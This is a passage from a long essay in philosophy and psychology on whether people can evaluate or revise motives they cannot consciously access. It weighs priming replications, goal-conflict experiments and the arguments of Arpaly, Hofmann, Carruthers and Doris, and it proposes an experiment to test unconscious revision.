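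That is nearly twice the effect of consciously set goals, which another meta-analysis put at 0.34. It would be surprising if a photograph worked so much better than deciding to do something. The smallest studies also had the largest effects, a common sign of publication bias. With about 30 people per group, a study would have only a 31% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.30.

Shanks and Vadillo used two methods to correct for this. One gave an estimate of 0.30, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.70. The other gave −0.71, with an interval from −1.30 to −0.12, which would mean that the photograph makes people much worse at their jobs. That is implausible, and Shanks and Vadillo attribute the negative value to sampling error. The corrections therefore cast serious doubt on the original average but do not provide a reliable replacement.

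In Replication Index's *Gary Latham* (2026), Schimmack found that 78% of the workplace priming effects reported by Latham, a leading proponent of the idea, and his close collaborators were significant, compared with 24% of those from other teams. Latham told Schimmack that his studies had probably all worked because he runs pilot studies first. Pilots can help researchers choose better materials, but they can't easily explain the results of four experiments that Latham published with Itzchakov in 2020. Pictures seemed to help people who also received feedback on their performance, but among people who received none, the pooled effect was 0.13, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.36.

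Schimmack is a committed critic and publishes these analyses on his own blog. Still, the split between teams comes from open data and matches what Mac Giolla and colleagues found.

### Comparing people with themselves

The defenders' most substantial reply concerns experimental design. Pashler, Coburn and Harris, who are sceptical about other kinds of priming, write in *Priming of Social Distance* (2012) that hundreds of laboratories have replicated word-recognition effects, such as people recognising "nurse" faster after seeing "doctor". These experiments usually show each person many words of each kind and compare that person's responses across the kinds, instead of comparing separate groups.

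Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, argue that this difference in design largely separates the reliable priming effects from the controversial ones. All 29 priming effects in Kahneman's chapter came from comparisons between separate groups. To show how much design matters, Sherman and Rivers reanalysed data from four reliable tasks using only one trial from each person. Three of the four effects were no longer significant.

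They also calculated how many people each design would need to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Word recognition needed 17 people if each person saw every combination of words, but 602 if the experimenters compared separate groups. In another task, people judge whether a blurred face looks threatening, and they say yes more often just after seeing a black man's face than a white man's. That task needs 74 people in the first design and 792 in the second.

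The calculation explains why a real effect could fail to replicate in a small study, but not why replications failed in large ones. The professor experiment had 4,493 participants, and Sherman and Rivers themselves cite nine experiments with 1,325 participants that found no evidence that thoughts of mating change what people buy. They do not claim that all the controversial effects would appear in larger samples. Shanks argued in 2017 that the distinction between designs does little to clarify the dispute.

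In the reliable tasks, people usually press one of two keys, often within a second or so of seeing the prime. Sherman and Rivers object to excluding this from "behaviour", since pressing a key is something people do and nobody has drawn a clear line between it and walking. That is a reasonable objection to how the word is used. They also credit Payne and colleagues with making some of the same arguments in 2016, in a paper reporting that words such as "gamble" made people more likely to bet in a simulated card game. Choosing a bet is a real decision, but a word can influence a choice between two options without giving anyone a goal that lasts for minutes and survives interruptions, as the goals reported in 2001 supposedly did.

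### What people were unaware of

Even a perfectly reliable effect would not show what people had failed to notice. Doyen and colleagues asked separately about the words, the walking and the link between them. When they showed students four pictures of different kinds of people and asked which the sentences had been about, primed students chose the old person more often than chance. The primed students who slowed down also tended to report walking more slowly. Yet about 95% saw no link between the puzzle and their walking.

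Moors's account suggests that Bargh, Chen and Burrows were too quick to treat participants' unawareness of the link between prime and behaviour as evidence that the effect was automatic. Someone can miss that link and still act intentionally or be able to stop. If Dai and colleagues are right that lowering a behaviour's value removes the effect of priming it, people have some control over how primes affect them.

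Most of the literature does not test the stronger claim that people are unaware of a goal. About 84% of the effects in Dai and colleagues' collection came from primes that people could see, and only 38% came from experiments with funnel debriefing. Hidden primes had a similar average effect, 0.41, but the same doubts about selection apply to that figure.

### Grading the claims

| Claim | Support | Main reason |
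|---|---|---|
| Reading a word speeds up recognition of related words | Strong | Replications in hundreds of laboratories |
| A prime can bias a quick judgement made just afterwards | Strong | Reliable results when each person sees every kind of prime |
| Incidental cues sometimes change more complex behaviour | Weak | Positive averages, but they depend on how one corrects for selection |
| Primed goals affect people only if they value the outcome | Weak | Few studies varied value, and raising it had no clear effect |
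| Old-age words slow people's walking, or thinking of professors improves their test scores | None that has held up | Failed independent replications |
| Goals that people do not know they have often guide their behaviour | None that has held up | Few experiments tested awareness of the goal itself |

These grades weaken Caruso's reply to Levy, which relied partly on the rudeness experiment. People may still often misjudge their motives, as the police-chief experiment suggests, but the priming literature gives little reason to think that stray words regularly create new motives.

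The failed replications do not support the access requirement, though. Even if people rarely pursue goals they are unaware of, they might still be able to evaluate a motive without conscious access to it.

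## Evaluating and revising motives without awareness

Suppose the envious reviewer's objections become milder although she never notices her envy. The envy may simply have weakened over time. It may be as strong as ever but checked by her wish to seem fair. Or she may have revised her motive, giving up the envy because it is no reason to reject a paper.

Reflective agency requires revising a motive. Checking a motive comes closer to this than weakening it does, because checking requires detecting a conflict with another goal or standard, but the stronger side can win even when the better reasons are against it. The difference between checking and revising may show only later. If the reviewer's wish to seem fair only checked her envy, the envy will return when she writes a review that nobody can trace to her, whereas a revised motive should stay away for as long as she accepts the reason against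 it.

Psychologists have reported both the weakening and the checking of motives without awareness, mostly in experiments that share the problems of other priming research. Nobody appears to have shown that people revise a motive they cannot report.

### Motives that lose their strength

In Custers and Aarts's account of unnoticed goals, the idea of an outcome motivates people through the positive feeling attached to it. *Goal priming and the affective-motivational route to nonconscious goal pursuit*, by Aarts, Custers and Veltkamp, also includes negative feeling in the account. Aarts, Custers and Holland had tested the effect of negative feeling in 2007 with 75 undergraduates, using a mouse task and a party lottery like those described earlier. Hidden words about socialising made the students work faster, but not if unpleasant words had accompanied them.

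Engeser, Hagemeyer and Aarts (2018), in *The nonconscious cessation of affiliative motivation*, repeated the comparison with 191 students. A word such as "party" appeared for 23 milliseconds between rows of Xs, followed by a visible word that was either neutral or unpleasant. The students then clicked on 35 squares as they appeared around the screen. Those who had seen the unpleasant words took 26.76 seconds and the others 25.97, a nonsignificant difference (d = 0.22). An experiment of this size would detect a true effect of 0.22 only about a third of the time, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the original finding. Engeser and colleagues also did not include a group with no hidden words about socialising, so they could not check that those words had motivated anyone.

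The effect was larger (d = 0.56) and significant among students who scored high on a questionnaire about wanting company. The theory predicts this, because these students had more positive feeling to lose, but this is a single result that needs replication.

In the awareness test, students said they recognised 25% of the hidden words and 28% of words that had never appeared, so they probably had not seen the hidden ones. But nobody asked them whether they still felt like going to a party. They may have noticed that their enthusiasm had dropped and been unaware only of the cause.

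Even a large and reliable effect would not be revision, because the pairing was arbitrary and the unpleasant words gave the students no information about parties and no reason to avoid them. If the words changed the students' motivation, they did so as a cold office might dampen the reviewer's envy. The change may also be brief. In a master's thesis at the University of Twente, Hillegers found that pairing smoking with unpleasant feeling reduced smokers' motivation for less than four minutes and never brought it below its normal level.

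Melissa Ferguson came closer to studying how people evaluate goals in 2007, when she measured their automatic responses to goals such as being thin. In a typical measure, a word flashes up just before an adjective that people have to classify as good or bad. If they classify good adjectives faster after "thin", they presumably have a positive response to thinness. According to Papies and Aarts, people with more positive responses resisted fattening food more in daily life and ate less of it in a taste test.

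"Evaluation" here means something like liking. A woman may respond warmly to the word "thin" and still think that her wish to be thin is a bad influence on her life. Ferguson's measure would pick up the warmth but not the judgement. The measure also does not establish that people were unaware of anything, because most people could say whether they would like to be thin. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* objects more broadly that psychologists cannot infer from the kind of test they used that the process behind a response is automatic, and that they need independent evidence about that process.

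### Motives held in check

For one goal to check another, the two must conflict. Kleiman and Hassin (2011), in *Non-conscious goal conflicts*, reported six experiments in which this seemed to happen without awareness. People who feel a conflict usually take longer to decide, make more variable decisions, and become more sensitive to information around them, so Kleiman and Hassin looked for these signs. One experiment also measured skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Kleiman and Hassin inferred that the conflicts were unconscious because the signs appeared even though participants did not seem to be aware of any conflict.

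The arousal makes the result more convincing, since people who were merely bored might also decide slowly and inconsistently. The evidence of unawareness is weaker, because a slight increase in felt conflict would be easy to miss in a small sample. The same problem applies to reports of motivation in the goal experiments.

Kleiman and Hassin then argued, in *When conflicts are good*, that an unnoticed conflict makes people more likely to consider an issue from opposing perspectives and less likely to look only for support for what they already think. Of these findings, this is perhaps the closest to the beginnings of reflection. However, the effect was on topics unrelated to the conflict, and the participants did not reconsider the conflicting goals themselves. If hidden conflicts do make people more open-minded, the reviewer might then discover her envy through ordinary conscious thought,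 which the access requirement allows.

In five studies published in 2003, Fishbach, Friedman and Kruglanski found that a temptation can bring to mind the goal it threatens. People recognised words for an important goal faster just after a word for something that tempted them away from it. Words for the goal, by contrast, tended to inhibit thoughts of the temptation. The pattern was stronger in people who were good at resisting temptation, and it did not seem to take up mental resources. When offered an apple or a chocolate bar, women who had waited in a room full of images of fattening food were more likely to take the apple than women who had waited in a neutral room.

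The women could see the food, though, and may have consciously reminded themselves to be careful. Food also does not always have this effect. In-Mind's *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments* describes Wolfgang Stroebe's rival theory that the smell of pizza makes dieters think about the pleasure of eating and inhibits the goal of dieting. Each theory could be right about different people. Successful dieters may have resisted so often that temptation now reminds them of their diet, while other dieters have never formed that link.

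Fishbach and Shah (2006), in *Self-control in action*, found a similar pattern in movements. People pushed a lever away faster in response to words for temptations, such as partying, and pulled it towards them faster in response to words for goals, such as studying. These quick responses can help people resist temptation, but they presuppose that studying matters more. A student who had good reason to go to the party, perhaps because a friend needed company, might push the lever away just as fast.

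In 1999, Moskowitz, Gollwitzer, Wasel and Schaal studied men with a strong, lasting commitment to treating women as equals. They identified these men by how hard each tried to make amends after a task had led him to describe women in stereotyped terms. In later experiments, these men and others saw a photograph of a man or a woman a fraction of a second before a word they had to respond to. The other men responded faster to stereotypically feminine words after a photograph of a woman, which suggests that the photograph had activated the stereotype. The committed men did not respond faster, although they knew the stereotype equally well and had too little time to suppress it deliberately.

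This is good evidence that a goal can work very fast, but the men knew about their commitment. In *The conscious roots of selfless, unconscious goals*, Moskowitz and Balcetis (2014) later traced unconscious goals to conscious choices that people make for the sake of their well-being. If so, a man who blocks a stereotype is carrying out a judgement he has already made, like Woodward's driver, who squeezes the steering wheel instead of reaching for his phone.

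None of these findings about conflict, temptation and stereotypes appears to have been tested in a large preregistered replication, as the professor experiment was. The studies that compare each person's reaction times to different words use the more dependable of the two priming designs. But claims about which people show the effect, such as successful dieters or committed egalitarians, depend on comparing separate and often small groups.

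### Inhibition and error detection with unseen stimuli

Experiments on perception test awareness better, because experimenters can control exactly what people see and question them after every trial. These experiments also examine abilities that reflection seems to need, such as stopping an action and noticing a mistake.

Simon van Gaal and colleagues asked people to press a key when a target appeared, but to hold back if a particular signal came first. On some trials, a second image followed the signal so quickly that people did not see the signal. In work published in 2008 and 2010, they found that the unseen signal still slowed people's responses and activated frontal brain areas involved in deliberate stopping. This is a problem for any theory in which those areas respond only to conscious signals.

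The unseen signal's effect seems to depend on a conscious instruction, however. In 2014, Chiu and Aron found that the signal slowed people only during a task in which its visible version meant "stop". The unseen signal triggered a rule the participants had already accepted, and they had not decided unconsciously that pressing the key was a bad idea.

Charles, Van Opstal, Marti and Dehaene (2013) tested whether people can detect their own errors in judging something they have not seen. Participants had to say quickly whether a briefly shown digit was larger or smaller than 5, then whether they had seen it and whether they thought they had made an error. About a tenth of a second after a mistake, the brain normally produces an electrical response called the error-related negativity. Charles and colleagues found this response only when people had seen the digit. Yet even when they had not, people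 could tell better than chance whether they had answered wrongly.

Charles and colleagues suggest two mechanisms, a conscious one that assesses each response and an unconscious one that makes a rough statistical estimate of how likely the response is to be right. The unconscious mechanism would allow some monitoring of information that never reached the workspace. In the moving-dots experiment described earlier, by contrast, hidden information improved people's decisions but did not affect their confidence.

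Scott, Dienes, Barrett, Bor and Seth (2014) found a stranger result, which they call blind insight. They analysed data from 450 people who studied strings of letters that followed complicated rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules and rated their confidence in each judgement. Some did no better than chance, yet were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. For instance, a person might get 50 of 100 answers right, and feel confident about 30 of the right answers but only 20 of the wrong ones. To avoid picking people who had merely been unlucky, Scott and colleagues used one set of answers to identify those at chance and a different set to test their confidence.

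It is puzzling that people could have information about whether an answer was right without using it to answer better. Whatever the explanation, they could see every string and report how confident they were, and lacked access only to the basis of their confidence. The people in the digit experiment could also say that they had probably made an error, but not how they knew. Both results count against a process version of the requirement for judging one's own answers. Neither shows that people can make such a judgement without being able to report it, because both experiments used the report as evidence of the judgement.

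Both experiments also took the person's aim as given. Someone who senses that she pressed the wrong key is judging her performance by the experimenter's rule. The reviewer might likewise sense that one of her objections was weak and replace it with a more damaging one, which would be sophisticated monitoring in the service of her envy.

### Selfish goals

In *The Selfish Goal*, Huang and Bargh (2014) propose that an active goal, conscious or not, changes how a person processes information and what she is inclined to do in ways that help achieve the goal, whether or not this is good for her. They use "selfish" as a metaphor, as biologists do with genes, to mean that the person behaves as if her goals cared only about their own completion. Because different goals dominate at different times, her behaviour can look inconsistent even though each goal operates consistently.

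An active goal is supposed to affect judgement as well as action. Bargh and Gollwitzer report that people evaluate almost everything differently depending on whether it helps or hinders their goal, and that this even affects which friends they consider their best. While the reviewer's envy was active, she might pay more attention to flaws in the paper and think better of a colleague who shared her doubts.

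This theory gives unconscious goals the most power and leaves the least room for unconscious reflection on them. If it is right, it is hard to see how anyone could evaluate such goals unconsciously. She would judge other things by the standard her envy supplied, but she would not judge the envy itself. Her wish to be fair might grow stronger and take over, but she would then be pursuing a different goal without having judged whether the envy had been a good reason.

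If a struggle between goals rules out unconscious reflection, it may rule out conscious reflection too. Huang and Bargh hold that conscious goals evolved from unconscious ones and share their structure, so the reviewer's decision to judge the paper on its merits would also be a case of the strongest goal winning. Anyone who uses the theory to support the access requirement has to explain what consciousness adds.

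Several commentators thought Huang and Bargh went too far. Mazzone (2014), in *The effects of being conscious*, suggests that they underestimate the conscious self and exaggerate how inconsistent people are, partly because they did not test their claims against concrete, long-term goals. Someone who trains for years to become a doctor does not seem to be controlled by whichever goal is active. Carruthers (2014), in *Unconsciously competing goals can collaborate or compromise*, accepts most of the theory but argues that two active goals can shape behaviour together, without either overriding the other. The reviewer might then write a lukewarm report, which would reflect how strong her envy and her fairness were rather than how much weight each deserved.

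Moskowitz and Balcetis object to the word "selfish" because a goal that succeeds puts an end to itself. This is true of many goals, but a person who stops wanting something because she now has it has not rejected the motive. Much of the evidence for the selfish-goal theory comes from goal priming, so it is better to treat the theory as one way unconscious motives might work than as an established limit on them.

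### Hassin's claim that the unconscious can do it all

Ran Hassin, who worked on the goal-conflict experiments, defends almost the opposite position. In *Yes It Can* (2013), he argued that unconscious processes can carry out every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can. If evaluating one's motives is such a function, the access requirement is false. Hassin's case is partly theoretical. Consciousness has little capacity and people have many goals to pursue at once, so they would be seriously handicapped if all their important functions had to wait for it.

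Hassin also relies on experiments, including one he published with Sklar and colleagues in 2012. Participants were shown a sum such as "9 − 3 − 4" in one eye while flashing patterns in the other kept them from noticing it. They were then faster to read out the correct answer than other numbers. If the result holds, unconscious processes can follow at least some rules, which Dijksterhuis and Nordgren had denied.

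Guido Hesselmann and Pieter Moors (not the Moors who wrote *Automaticity*) replied in 2015 that the existing data justify only a "definitely maybe". Some of the evidence has weakened since then. In 2011, Mudrik and colleagues reported that hidden pictures of odd scenes, such as someone putting a chessboard in an oven, entered awareness sooner than hidden pictures of ordinary scenes. This suggested that people had unconsciously related the objects to their settings, but in 2016 Pieter Moors and colleagues found no conclusive evidence for the effect.

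A further reply, which does not depend on any one experiment, is that even if people can do arithmetic, detect errors and stop a movement without awareness, it does not follow that they can combine these abilities. To revise her envy, the reviewer has to register it, relate it to what she believes about fairness, and change the motive as a result. The experiment with coins that people could not win, described earlier, suggests that unconscious processing is bad at combining information in particular. Still, Hassin's claim is about what the unconscious can do, so a single clear case of unconscious revision would show that he is right about motives.

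### How to test for revision without access

A convincing experiment needs a motive that people cannot report and a reason that counts against it. The reason can be shown openly, since an inaccessible motive would be enough to refute the content version. This also avoids having to convey an argument in words flashed too fast to read. That would be difficult, because *Degree and Complexity of Non-conscious Emotional Information Processing*, a review of experiments with masked words and pictures, finds the evidence for unconscious evaluation less convincing when people see the items only in masked form.

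The experiment could run as follows:

1. Participants play a game for money against many other people, each represented by a symbol. They win slightly more often when players with rounded symbols lose, a pattern too faint to notice. Over hundreds of rounds, they may come to favour moves that harm those players.
2. The experimenters block those moves and offer new ones. Participants with a goal, and not just a habit, should find another way to harm the same players, even at a small cost to themselves.
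3. The experimenters interrupt a random half of the participants and ask what they are trying to do and whether they treat any players differently. They then pay participants for correctly guessing which of two players they have been working against. The other half continue undisturbed, because the questions might bring the motive to mind.
4. Everyone reads one of three messages. The relevant message explains that the program cheated some players earlier and gave the participant their points, which she may keep. The irrelevant message is about cheating in a different game, from which she gained nothing. The neutral message is about the display.
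5. The next day, participants play a new game, and the experimenters measure whether they still treat players with rounded symbols worse than the others.

The relevant message gives participants a reason to distrust their motive, since they are biased against certain players only because they profited from cheating those players. But the message does not identify them. A participant who consciously resolves to play more fairly can only be kinder to everyone, which would leave the difference in how she treats the two kinds of player about the same. To lose her bias against the rounded symbols in particular, she would have to connect the message with a motive she cannot report. She keeps the points, so the reward is no smaller than before.

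The possible explanations predict different results for the bias on the second day:

| What happened to the motive | Relevant message | Irrelevant message | Neutral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| It faded with time | Smaller | Smaller | Smaller |
| Unpleasant feeling weakened it | Smaller | Smaller | Unchanged |
| A goal of fairness checked it | Smaller, but returns when fairness is not at stake | Possibly the same | Unchanged |
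| The participant revised it for a reason | Smaller, and stays smaller | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The experimenters could separate revising from checking by adding a round against computer programs with the same symbols, where nobody can be treated unfairly. They should also vary how good the reason is. If the message adds that the cheated players had agreed to the handicap in advance, the reason is much weaker and most of the effect should disappear. The effect should also be larger in people who care more about fair play.

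The experimenters would need about 525 people per message to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.2 between two messages. They should not just analyse whoever did badly on the awareness questions, because some people who know their motive will do badly by chance. Like Scott and colleagues, they could use one set of questions to select people and another to check that those people were unaware. They would also have to repeat the questions after the message, in case it led participants to work out what they had been doing.

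Another group should learn about their bias just before they read the relevant message. If the informed participants gave up the bias and the uninformed participants did not, that would support the access requirement but not prove it. If the uninformed participants also gave it up, and independent laboratories replicated the result, the content version would be false. The capacity version could still be true, because people told about the motive might well recognise it and think it over.

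## Whether conscious reflection does the work credited to it

Some philosophers already reject requirements like the access requirement, without an experiment of this kind. They argue that conscious reflection does much less than people suppose, drawing on stories, the structure of reasoning and evidence about self-knowledge. If people often respond well to reasons they have never consciously considered, perhaps they can also judge their motives without conscious reflection.

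### Huckleberry Finn and dawning

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn, a white boy, drifts down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck accepts the morality of the slave-owning town where he grew up. When Jim talks of buying or stealing his own children out of slavery, Huck feels so guilty about helping him that he sets off in a canoe to report him. Two slave hunters stop Huck and ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but cannot get the words out, so he says the man is white. Afterward he is convinced that he has done wrong.

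The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that Huck deserves praise. As Clarke explains in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* (2020), she argues that throughout the journey Huck notices things that show Jim to be a person like himself, though he never thinks them over. She thinks this is largely why he fails to betray Jim. Akrasia is acting against one's own better judgement, usually for the worse. Philosophers call cases like Huck's inverse akrasia, because he acts against his better judgement and does the right thing.

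Another of Arpaly's characters, Emily, believes that she should finish her doctorate in chemistry. She is restless and unhappy because the programme suits neither her talents nor her character, and one day she quits on impulse, calling herself lazy. According to *acting rationally* (2019), she quits rationally without having deliberated about it. Arpaly also describes cases of "dawning", in which someone's view changes for good reasons without deliberation. For instance, after years of reading her rival's work, the envious reviewer might find that she no longer hopes he will fail.

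One could use these cases against the access requirement as follows:

1. Huck, Emily and people who experience dawning respond to good reasons that they have not consciously considered.
2. Responding to a good reason in this way is a way of evaluating one's motives.
3. So people can evaluate their motives without conscious access to the reasons.

Arpaly's claims are about praise and rationality, so she needs only the first premise. Levy's answer applies to the second. King and Carruthers discuss his example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she picks the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date affects what she does, but she has not considered whether it is a reason to stay at home. Levy can similarly say that Jim's humanity influences Huck, but Huck has never weighed it against his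 belief that helping Jim is wrong.

The end of the novel fits Levy's description. Jim is a captive again, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer insists on making the rescue as elaborate as the escapes in adventure stories. For three weeks, the boys fill Jim's cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a candlestick in his food, which badly damages his teeth, and Huck is delighted with how well it works. Clarke doubts that Huck ever recognised Jim as a person. Even if he did on the raft, the recognition had little effect elsewhere, as one would expect if he had never compared it with his other beliefs. These scenes help us judge whether Huck is a good example, though a novel is not evidence of how real minds work.

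Arpaly could rightly reply that conscious deliberation served Huck even worse, since it led him to conclude that he should betray Jim. But the access requirement does not imply that conscious evaluations are good. Clarke also points out that Huck gives up deliberating after he meets the slave hunters and decides to do "whichever come handiest at the time". He therefore never examines the beliefs about slavery that misled him.

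Dawning is a better case against the requirement. If the reviewer can say what she used to want and why she was wrong to want it, but not how she came to change, her case counts against the process version. It would count against the content version only if she could not have reported the motive or the reasons while the change was happening. The descriptions of dawning don't establish that. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether she responded to a good reason or her envy wore off.

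### The regress of deliberation

Deliberation takes effort, and people choose when to start it and when to stop. In 2012, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder used this fact against the view that people act for reasons only because they deliberate:

1. Deliberating is a voluntary activity, and people do it for reasons.
2. If people could do something for a reason only by first deliberating about it, they would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end.
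3. Nobody can do that.
4. So people can do some things for reasons without deliberating, and deliberating is one of them.

Arpaly and Schroeder consider deliberation a valuable tool, but think that people use it through the same nondeliberative abilities that guide them the rest of the time. The reviewer, for instance, asked herself about her tone because she cared about fairness, without first deliberating about whether to ask. McAninch (2015) discusses a similar objection to the requirement that agents recognise their reasons by reflecting on them.

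The argument is sound against its target, but it does not lead to a regress for the content version, because having access to something is not an activity. The reviewer's envy can be accessible to her without her having deliberated to make it so.

The process version is more vulnerable because of a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895. A tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw the conclusion until Achilles adds a third premise, that if the first two are true, so is the conclusion. The tortoise accepts that too, then asks for a fourth premise linking the first three to the conclusion, and so on forever. Hofmann (2024), in *Rationality and Reflection*, concludes from this that responding to a reason involves a skill, which no number of further beliefs can replace. At some point, the reviewer has to conclude that she should delete her unfair paragraphs. A process version that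 required her to justify every step consciously would be impossible to satisfy, though she might still be able to list the steps.

### Hofmann's argument from entanglement

Hofmann's main target is the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that responding rationally to a reason requires being able to recognise it as a reason. McDowell doesn't think people must exercise this ability every time, so his view resembles the capacity version of the access requirement. Hofmann replies that conscious reasoning is "entangled" with unconscious processes:

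1. Much conscious reasoning starts from perceptions, which unconscious processes in the visual system produce.
2. Whether the reasoning gives a person knowledge depends on whether those processes worked properly.
3. She cannot tell by introspection whether they did.
4. So she is often unable to recognise a perception as a good reason, even when she responds to it rationally.

Suppose someone sees a grey object and believes it is grey. If the object were blue and an illusion made it look grey, she would form the same belief in the same way. She might know that the lighting is good, but she would have learned this by perception too, which raises the same problem. Asking someone else would help, but if she had to ask, she could not know anything by sight alone.

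The best reply is that someone who cannot recognise an illusion may still be able to recognise a genuine perception. Dreamers usually cannot tell that they are dreaming, for example, but a person who is awake may still know that she is awake. Hofmann would answer that introspection gives a person no additional grounds in the good case than in the bad one. Philosophers have long disputed this, but the access requirement does not depend on who is right. The reviewer's thought that she was envious also came from unconscious processes she could not inspect, but she could have access to her envy without being able to certify how the thought arose.

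Hofmann also asks why an unused capacity should matter. He observes that a bridge is safe because of the weight it could carry, but a football team wins because of the goals it actually scores. This is a fair challenge to anyone who says that a particular response was rational because the person could have reflected on it. It has less force against the capacity version, which is about what makes someone a reflective agent. Being a reflective agent, like the safety of a bridge, depends on what is possible, whereas whether she evaluated her envy on a given afternoon depends on what she actually did.

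Hofmann's conclusion is about rationality in general. He thinks that animals and small children can respond to reasons, and that reflecting on reasons is a further achievement. Reflective agency is part of that achievement by definition, so he could be right about rationality even if evaluating a motive requires access to it.

### Whether a second look is more reliable

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith doubts that reflection corrects mistakes as well as it is reputed to. A person's scrutiny of a belief may be unreliable, just as the belief may be, because both are products of a fallible mind. Someone who looks for bias in her own thinking and finds none may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

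Experiments on confabulation support him. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly all denied that it had affected them.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues reported an effect they call choice blindness. Participants chose the more attractive face from each pair of photographs. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. In a later experiment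 with moral statements, 69% of participants accepted at least one of two statements that the experimenters had secretly reversed.

These results are easier to interpret than most priming results, because the swap plainly happened and the false explanation can be seen in individual trials. They show that a sincere and fluent explanation is poor evidence that someone knows why she did something. But the participants may have had good reasons for their original choices, and choosing between two strangers' faces gave them little cause to examine their motives.

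Scrutiny can also be useful without being more reliable than what it scrutinises. Suppose that 70% of a person's motives are good, and that she judges any given motive correctly 70% of the time. Out of 100 motives, she would keep 49 of the 70 good ones and 9 of the 30 bad ones:

49 / (49 + 9) ≈ 84%

So 84% of the motives she kept would be good, compared with 70% before. But this assumes that her mistakes in reflecting are independent of the flaws in her motives. If the bad motives also bias her in their favour, so that she keeps all 30 of them, the share of good motives falls to 62%. The participants in the police-chief experiment seem to have been in this position, since their preference for a man also shaped the criterion by which they judged the candidates.

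Kornblith's doubt is compatible with every version of the access requirement, because even an unreliable evaluation may need access. But it weakens one reason for caring about the requirement, which is the hope that people will correct their motives once they become conscious of them.

### Carruthers: only sensory contents are broadcast

Peter Carruthers accepts the global workspace theory, as Levy does, but draws a much more radical conclusion from it:

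1. A mental state is access-conscious only if the workspace broadcasts it.
2. The workspace broadcasts only sensory contents, such as sights, sounds, mental images and inner speech.
3. Judgements and decisions are not sensory.
4. So judgements and decisions are never conscious.

Carruthers accepts that meanings can accompany sensory contents, as when someone sees an animal as a dog or understands a sentence as she hears it. So when the reviewer says to herself that envy is no reason to reject the paper, she is conscious of a meaningful sentence. But he thinks the sentence is not her verdict, because she could say it and carry on as before. It changes her review only if unconscious processes act on it, perhaps because she wants to do what she has told herself to do. He thinks people learn what they have judged and decided by interpreting their own inner speech, feelings and behaviour, much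 as they interpret other people. If he is right, we should expect mistakes like choice blindness.

One could object that Carruthers sets too strict a standard for a conscious decision. Signing a contract creates an agreement, even though the agreement has no effect unless the parties or a court act on it. An inner sentence might likewise be a decision because of the role such sentences normally play. Carruthers can reply that a decision should settle what to do, and the sentence does so only with the help of further unconscious reasoning. The disagreement seems partly to be about how to use the word "decision".

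If Carruthers is right, reflection is a cycle in which unconscious processes produce a sentence or an image, the workspace broadcasts it, and many processes respond, one of which produces the next sentence. The judging would happen between broadcasts. Reflection could still help, just as writing down a long multiplication helps even though the arithmetic is done in the head. The process version would be false, because the decisive steps would never be accessible. The content and capacity versions could still be true if they required only that a sentence about the envy enter the workspace, not direct awareness of the envy.

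King and Carruthers also describe an unconscious process that comes closer to evaluation. A system they call the relevance network monitors things a person is not attending to, including memories, and compares them with her standing values and goals. If one of them matters enough, it captures her attention. This is how people at a noisy party hear their own name in a conversation they weren't following. They call the result an unconscious decision about what to attend to. They suggest that the woman who forgot her anniversary may have registered the date when she looked at her calendar, but that the date mattered less to her then than arranging to see her friends.

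This is a good reason to weaken Levy's first premise, because it suggests that contents outside the workspace can interact with at least some of what a person values. The reviewer's own reflection may have started this way, since the harshness of her sentences must have caught her attention before she could ask about it. But the process only determines whether something is worth attending to. A cruel sentence might also have caught her attention because she was proud of it. After noticing her tone, she still had to work out that it came from envy and decide what to do about that.

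### Doris: causes that nobody would accept as reasons

John Doris relies more heavily on experiments. In *Talking to Our Selves*, he discusses a psychology department where people paid for their tea and coffee by putting money in an honesty box. They paid nearly three times as much per litre of milk when the payment notice had a picture of eyes on it as when it had a picture of flowers. Doris calls a cause like this a defeater if the person is unaware of it and would not accept it as a reason for what she did. His argument runs roughly as follows:

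1. If agency requires accurate reflection, an act that results from a defeater is not an exercise of agency.
2. So to credit an act to agency, one must be able to confidently rule out defeaters.
3. Experiments have revealed so many unexpected defeaters that nobody can rule them out for any particular act.
4. So if agency requires accurate reflection, nobody can confidently credit any act to it.

Doris does not conclude that people lack agency. He thinks that they have it, and that it therefore does not require accurate reflection.

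Much of Doris's evidence has weakened. Some of it comes from research on priming, where independent replications have mostly failed. May (2018), in *A Limited Skeptical Threat*, cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies in which images of watching eyes had a small effect that soon faded. In an online discussion of *Talking to Our Selves*, Doris also agreed that researchers had assumed, rather than demonstrated, that these images influence people unconsciously.

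Doris anticipated that individual studies might fail, and replied that he had plenty of others. This is only a partial defence. If 20 independent findings each had a 10% chance of being true, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was. But one true finding would show only that defeaters exist, and supporting the third premise requires many of the findings to hold up. The findings are also not independent if the same publication bias affected all of them.

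The size of the effects matters too. May argues that influences on people's choices tend to be substantial or arbitrary, but seldom both. Being in a hurry can have a large effect on whether someone helps a stranger, but many people would accept it as a reason for not stopping. Faint disgust is an arbitrary influence on a moral judgement, and its effect is usually small. Suppose a picture of eyes raises the share of people who pay from 50% to 55% and puts nobody off paying. Only 5 of every 55 payers, or 9%, paid because of the eyes, so we can be fairly confident that any given payer would have paid anyway. In the original study, about two thirds of the money would have been due to the eyes.

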